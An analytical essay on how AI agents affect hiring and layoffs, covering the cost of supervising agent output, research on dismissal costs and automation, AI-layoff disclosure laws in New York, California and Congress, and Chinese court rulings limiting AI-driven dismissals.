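Agents are easy to start, but someone has to direct them and check their work. Hochstein, who writes about software and complex systems, points to the study's estimates that reading everything the agents produce in a week would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. Engineers can run tests instead of reading every line, but Anthropic still found that human attention limited what the agents could do. The share of employees' Claude sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%.

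The cost of supervising AI can cancel the advantage of being able to stop using it at no cost. In the forms example, an employee takes about 12 minutes to process each form. If someone on the same pay spent three minutes checking each form the AI processed, AI would cost $7.25 a form instead of $6. The company would then hire people no matter how much it cost to dismiss them.

*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) also points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Engineers submitted five times as many code changes as six months earlier, but the study cautions that more code is not necessarily better code. Agent hours are therefore a poor guide to how many people Anthropic would have needed without AI.

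Hochstein also worries that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones. Anthropic's managers increasingly look for judgement and the ability to work independently, which people usually develop in junior jobs. One successful company can train too few people with little harm to itself, because it can recruit experienced people trained elsewhere, but if every company does this, they will all run short of experienced engineers.

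Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), which covered an earlier Anthropic study of AI and jobs, noted that the company benefits from presenting its technology to customers and investors as revolutionary. A finding that agents work most of the hours and that junior staff are less needed could help Anthropic do that, although it could also alarm politicians and recruits.

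*Young Workers Haven't Been Replaced by AI* raises a different objection to earlier research on junior hiring. It points out that the decline began in late 2022, and that companies may have been correcting for hiring too many people after the pandemic. This explanation does not fit Anthropic, which was still growing rapidly in 2026. But Anthropic may have attracted more experienced applicants as it became better known, and hired fewer juniors for that reason alone. Some of its managers did say that AI had made them hire less, but they were a minority.

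### Does costly dismissal speed up automation?

If high dismissal costs make managers choose AI over new staff, laws that protect jobs could hasten automation. Some earlier evidence supports this. American employers used more temps after courts made dismissals riskier, and some French companies used more fixed-term contracts where dismissals would attract more blame. These employers avoided permanent staff but still hired people. Huetsch's research on American unions is more relevant to automation, because it found that employment in occupations exposed to automation fell faster where unions made it costlier to cut existing staff.

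Research on industrial robots mostly finds the opposite. Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto (2022), in *Robots and Labor Regulation*, compared industries in 19 Western countries from 2006 to 2016 and found that stricter dismissal laws were associated with less adoption of robots. They suggest that dismissal costs make investment in robots riskier. Suppose a robot costs $200,000 and replaces two workers, saving $100,000 a year. It pays for itself in two years if dismissals are free, but in three and a half if each dismissal costs $75,000. If the robot then works badly, the company has already spent the money and no longer has the workers.

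In industries that rely heavily on expensive equipment, strict dismissal laws discouraged robot adoption less than elsewhere, or may even have encouraged it. Traverso and colleagues take this as a hint that companies use robots to weaken their employees' bargaining power. Workers who can shut down expensive equipment can demand more, as New York's newspaper printers did, and laws that make them hard to dismiss may strengthen their position.

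Comparisons between countries cannot show that the laws caused these differences, since countries with strict laws also differ in wages, taxes and the kinds of factories they have. *The complementarity between automation and flexible labour contracts* (2025), a study of individual Italian companies, describes the two as complements, meaning each makes the other more useful. If so, companies that can shed workers easily have more reason to automate, which is the opposite of what we would expect if job protection spurred automation.

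Workplaces with other worker protections seem to automate more. Belloc (2022), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, found that workplaces with employee representatives used more robots and advanced digital tools, regardless of how much say the representatives had over dismissals. If costly dismissals had driven companies to automate, the link should have been stronger where representatives could obstruct dismissals. Representatives may instead help managers introduce machines by winning staff over, or large modern workplaces may be more likely to have both representatives and advanced technology.

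None of this evidence directly measures how dismissal costs affect the use of on-demand AI. A company has to buy a robot before it knows how well the robot will work, and often has to dismiss people to recover the money. It can try an AI agent on new work for a few weeks and stop if the results are poor. The risk that seems to deter companies from buying robots is therefore much smaller with AI, while the risk of hiring someone they may later have to dismiss is unchanged.

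Strict dismissal rules, or a strong fear of blame, could then affect two companies in opposite ways. An insurer with 1,000 long-serving clerks, few of whom leave, would automate more slowly because it would have to pay to remove them. A new competitor that expected to need 1,000 clerks, but was unsure for how long, might never hire them.

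## Laws that require companies to report AI job losses

American layoff law requires employers to report only when they end existing jobs in large numbers, so a company that decides not to hire 1,000 clerks has nothing to report. Since 2025, three states have adopted rules requiring employers to say whether AI caused such layoffs. Bills in Congress and New York would also cover some of the positions that companies leave unfilled.

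### Sixty days' notice

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988, known as the WARN Act, gives people time to look for work before a mass layoff. An employer must write to the affected employees or their representative, the state and the local government 60 days in advance. The act applies to employers with at least 100 full-time employees, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026), an analysis of a state bill. They must give notice if, within 30 days, they

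- close a plant, and 50 or more people lose their jobs
- lay off 500 or more people at one site
- lay off 50 to 499 people at one site, if they make up at least 33% of its full-time staff.

Some states have stricter versions. California requires notice of any layoff of 50 people at a workplace with 75 or more employees, regardless of the share of staff affected. New York's law applies to companies with as few as 50 employees (SHRM, *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*) and requires 90 days' notice (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025).

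Large employers can stay below the federal thresholds by spreading out their layoffs. The act adds together smaller cuts at one site within 90 days, unless the employer shows that the cuts had separate causes. An insurer with 10,000 people at one site could lay off 2,000 of them in five batches of 400, each just over 90 days apart, and finish in about a year without filing a federal notice, as long as it closed no whole unit. California would require a notice for each batch. The insurer could avoid this by laying off 49 people a month, but that would take more than three years, about twice as long as attrition of 12% a year.

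These laws do not cover attrition. California defines a layoff as "a separation from a position for lack of funds or lack of work", so someone who quits has not been laid off, even if software takes over their work. Deciding not to create a job is not a layoff either, because no one is separated from a position.

### New York's empty boxes

In January 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, told the state's Department of Labor to find out whether AI was causing layoffs. The state did this by changing its layoff notice form, without changing the law behind it. Since March 2025, employers filing a notice have had to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses, and those who tick it must name the technology, such as AI or robots.

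No employer in New York is known to have ticked the box. By February 2026 the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI*. The employers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had all talked publicly about adopting AI, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reported in December that there had still been no notice citing AI, but gave no newer count.

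One explanation is that AI had replaced hardly any of these workers. In Gartner's study of 2025 layoffs, about 1% followed from AI making staff more productive. If New York was similar, about 280 of the 28,300 workers lost their jobs this way, and those 280 might all have worked for one or two employers. If one employer in 100 had replaced staff with AI, there would be about a one in five chance that a group of 162 employers included none that had.

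But the question on the form is much broader than that. Gartner found that 13% to 21% of layoffs had some connection with AI, mostly because companies were shifting money to it. At those rates, 3,700 to 5,900 of the New York workers would have been laid off in cuts connected with AI. An employer that cut staff to pay for data centres could honestly say that automation had not contributed, but it is harder to believe that all 162 employers would have reached that conclusion if they had answered candidly.

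The other explanation is that employers had nothing to gain from ticking the box. Sarah Rodehorst, who runs a personnel-software company, told Bloomberg that there was "real reputational risk" in attributing a layoff to AI, according to Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Only the employer knows why it cut jobs, so the state would struggle to prove an answer wrong.

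Employers have been much readier to name AI to other audiences than on state forms. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a survey of 1,000 American hiring managers in which 59% admitted to emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes, because it "plays better with stakeholders". Crediting AI may impress investors, but employers have no such reason to credit it on a state form. The private count of announced job cuts may therefore exaggerate AI's role while the New York forms understate it.

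### How California dropped its hiring notice

California came close to making employers report hiring freezes. A bill by state senator Eloise Gómez Reyes initially required 90 days' notice before AI displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. By July 2026 the threshold was 50 workers and the notice period 60 days, but the bill would still have required employers to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI, even if people already in that occupation kept their jobs. Employers would have had to name the occupation, the tasks and the AI product, and say how many recently occupied posts they had decided not to fill.

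At that stage the bill applied only to job losses caused "in whole" by AI. Business groups objected that nobody could establish the cause of a layoff so precisely. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which represents technology companies, said it was nearly impossible to prove that AI was the only cause, and cited New York's empty boxes as evidence. The committee agreed that hardly any layoffs have a single cause, and Reyes agreed to change the wording to "in whole or in substantial part".

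The bill that the governor signed on 30 September 2026 does not include the hiring notice. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), employers that already have to announce a mass layoff must also state how many of the job losses are substantially due to AI or other automation, which tasks the technology will take over and what type of system it is. They must put the words "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of the notice. Giella reports that the law takes effect in July 2027, though the statute names no date.

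The state requires its Employment Development Department to report to the legislature on AI and hiring by January 2028, instead of requiring a hiring notice. The report may include recommendations for a hiring notice, but the department can meet the requirement by summarising existing research. The section that calls for the report expires a year later.

Connecticut's rule, in force since October 2026, is also tied to layoff notices. New York's AI Labor Information Act, which the legislature passed in June 2026, would instead require a yearly report from every company that does business in the state and either employs more than 50 people or is publicly traded, even if it has laid no one off. The bill was still waiting for Governor Hochul's signature in early September, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026). The CHRO Association, a group for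 personnel executives, thought a veto was plausible because she had vetoed other AI bills under pressure from business.

The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) would require companies to estimate how many employees AI had displaced, how many it had led them to hire, and how many "positions previously filled" they had decided to leave empty because of it. A company that failed to report could be fined up to $500 a day, or $182,500 a year, which is trivial for a large employer. The state could waive the fine if the company corrected the failure within 90 days.

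### The Warner–Hawley bill

In November 2025 Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a similar bill in the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025). It would apply to publicly traded companies and federal agencies. The Department of Labor would decide which large private companies to include. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, they would report

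- how many people they had laid off substantially because AI had replaced or automated their work
- how many they had hired because of AI
- how many posts, occupied at some point in the prior quarter, they had decided not to fill because of AI
- how many people they were retraining because of AI.

The Department would publish the results within 60 days of the end of the quarter. The bill went to a Senate committee, and two Democrats and a Republican introduced a version in the House in June 2026. Congress had passed neither by early December.

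The third item covers attrition, which makes the bill broader than any layoff notice. But a company could avoid reporting a post by delaying its decision. Suppose a claims clerk quits in January and the insurer says it is reviewing the post. If it decides in May that AI will do the work, it must report the post, because someone held it in the first quarter. If it decides in July, it doesn't have to, because the post was empty for the whole of the prior quarter. The bill also sets no penalty for a late, false or missing report.

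### Counting a job that nobody advertised

Neither bill would count a post that never existed. Suppose an insurer starts the year with 10,000 employees and its business grows by 5%, so that without AI it would need 10,500 people by December. During the year 1,200 people leave and it hires 900, ending with 9,700. AI does the work of the other 800. Of those missing jobs, 300 are posts that people left and 500 are posts that growth would have created. The insurer would report:

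| Rule | AI-related job losses reported |
|---|---|
| Layoff notices, federal or state | 0 |
| Warner–Hawley bill | 300 |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | 300 |
| California's abandoned hiring notice | 0 to 300, depending on whether hiring for an occupation has ended for good |

One of Anthropic's customers planned to hire document reviewers and then did not. If nobody had ever held those jobs, neither bill would count them.

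A legislator could add a line for jobs never created, but companies would have to estimate what they would have done without AI. Let N be the workforce at the start of the year, g the growth in the amount of work, p the growth in output per person that would have happened anyway, and N′ the workforce at the end. The number of jobs missing because of AI is then

N(1 + g)/(1 + p) − N′.

The insurer knows N and N′ from its payroll and can measure g fairly well, but it has to guess p. If p is zero, AI accounts for 800 missing jobs. The number falls to 594 if p is 2% and to 300 if p is 5%. If p is a little above 8%, AI has eliminated no jobs. A manager who wanted a small number could say that better training and ordinary software would have raised productivity without AI, and nobody could prove otherwise. Growth may also depend on AI. If the insurer won its extra customers by using the savings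 from AI to cut premiums, it would have needed only 10,000 people without AI, and the number of missing jobs falls to 300.

Hiring plans have the advantage of being written down, but if a reporting law uses them to measure AI job losses, managers can set them to get the result they want. A company that wants to look advanced can budget for 500 recruits it does not need and then credit AI for doing without them, while one that wants to avoid attention can plan for none.

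Employers also have some discretion in how they report the posts that the bills cover. If a claims clerk leaves and the insurer hires a data engineer, the insurer can say either that it filled the vacancy or that it abolished one post and created another. If AI replaces an outside supplier's staff, the client has no job losses of its own to report.

Companies could report headcount, hires and departures for each occupation and age group without having to say what caused the changes. These figures come from payroll records, which an auditor can check. Klarna's annual report, for example, shows how sharply the number of younger employees has fallen, whether or not readers believe its chief executive's claims about AI. Researchers could then compare companies that adopted AI at different times, as Raymond and Dillon did with Copilot. This would not show why any one post went unfilled, but it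 would give a better estimate of AI's total effect on jobs than thousands of managers' guesses.

### Would disclosure help?

Supporters argue that without these laws, governments learn about job losses only after people are out of work. Hawley cites predictions that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years, and Sara Jacobs, who sponsors the House bill, wants data on hiring and retraining as well as layoffs so that Congress can prepare. Californian unions called their bill a small but crucial first step. These arguments are stronger for reports on hiring than for layoff notices. Workers find out about their own layoffs anyway, but a student choosing a course has no way to know that large employers have stopped recruiting for the job it leads to. Students could have learned this from California's abandoned notice, if companies had filed it honestly.

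Opponents say the figures would be nearly meaningless. The Business Council of New York State argues in *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)* that companies cannot separate the effects of AI from those of the economy or routine restructuring. The range from zero to 800 in the insurer's case supports this objection, but the objection does not apply to payroll figures, which companies can report without judging causes. The Council also fears that reports would expose trade secrets and discourage companies from adopting AI. New York's bill would require companies to describe to the state how they use AI. The state would have to publish aggregate figures, and the bill does not rule out publishing more detail.

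The Warner–Hawley bill may put companies' reputations at more risk, because the Department would have to publish the data underlying its reports as well as the totals. The bill offers confidentiality only to private companies, so a newspaper might be able to rank listed companies by the number of people they had replaced, which would embarrass those that had answered most honestly.

Disclosure could also push companies towards hiring freezes. Suppose AI would save the insurer $30,000 a year for each of 2,000 jobs, and each layoff costs $20,000. Laying off all 2,000 people immediately, rather than relying on 12% attrition, would avoid about 1,700 person-years of surplus work. That would save $51 million and cost $40 million, a net gain of $11 million, or $5,500 per person. If a notice headed "technology displacement" would cost the insurer more than that in lost goodwill, it would do better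 to stop hiring. Under California's law, it would then have nothing to report. Existing staff would be safer and the cut would take 1.7 years longer, but the state would lose its only record of the job losses, and the young people affected would get no warning.

For now, companies can leave AI out of a layoff notice more easily than they can freeze hiring. If states started to check what companies report, companies would have a stronger incentive to freeze hiring instead of laying people off. A law that publicized unfilled posts as much as layoffs would weaken that incentive, and the Warner–Hawley bill partly does so. But growing companies could still automate without reporting anything, since the jobs they never create would not count.

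### Chinese courts and the cost of dismissal

Chinese courts have made it more expensive to replace an employee with AI, rather than requiring employers to report it. On 28 April 2026 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court published the case of Zhou, a technology worker who had checked sentences written by AI. When AI took over the checking, his company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan a month, a 40% pay cut. He refused, and the company dismissed him, citing restructuring and reduced staffing needs, according to Daily FT's *Chinese Court rules firms can’t lay off workers because of AI*. The company offered severance of 311,695 yuan, but Zhou asked for more and won at arbitration and in two courts.

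Chinese law allows an employer to dismiss someone after a "major change in objective circumstances" that makes the contract impossible to continue. The Hangzhou court held that replacement by AI did not meet this condition. It also noted that the company was not downsizing or in difficulty, Fortune (2026) reports. A Beijing ruling in the case of a man named Liu, who had collected data by hand, held that adopting AI is a company's deliberate choice, not an unforeseeable event. Employers are expected to retrain such workers or offer them a reasonable alternative, according to Caixin Global (2026).

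*Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings* (Jungco, 2026) reports that Zhou's company had to pay more than 260,000 yuan, or about $38,000. That is over ten months of his old salary, apparently on top of the severance. In terms of the French model of dismissals, the ruling raises the legal cost c, whereas disclosure raises the blame b. Even a company that does not care about its reputation, and so can ignore b, has to pay c.

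The Chinese rule is also harder to evade by giving another reason for the dismissal. Zhou's employer called it restructuring, as an employer in New York might, but Zhou had a financial reason to challenge that description and could do so in court. Nobody has a similar reason to challenge a New York employer that leaves the box unticked. But employers in real difficulty can still cut staff lawfully under the Chinese rule, so some may wait for a bad year to do so and give the work to AI.

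Neither ruling helps people a company decides not to hire. An employer that reads about Zhou's case may keep its current staff but not replace anyone who leaves.
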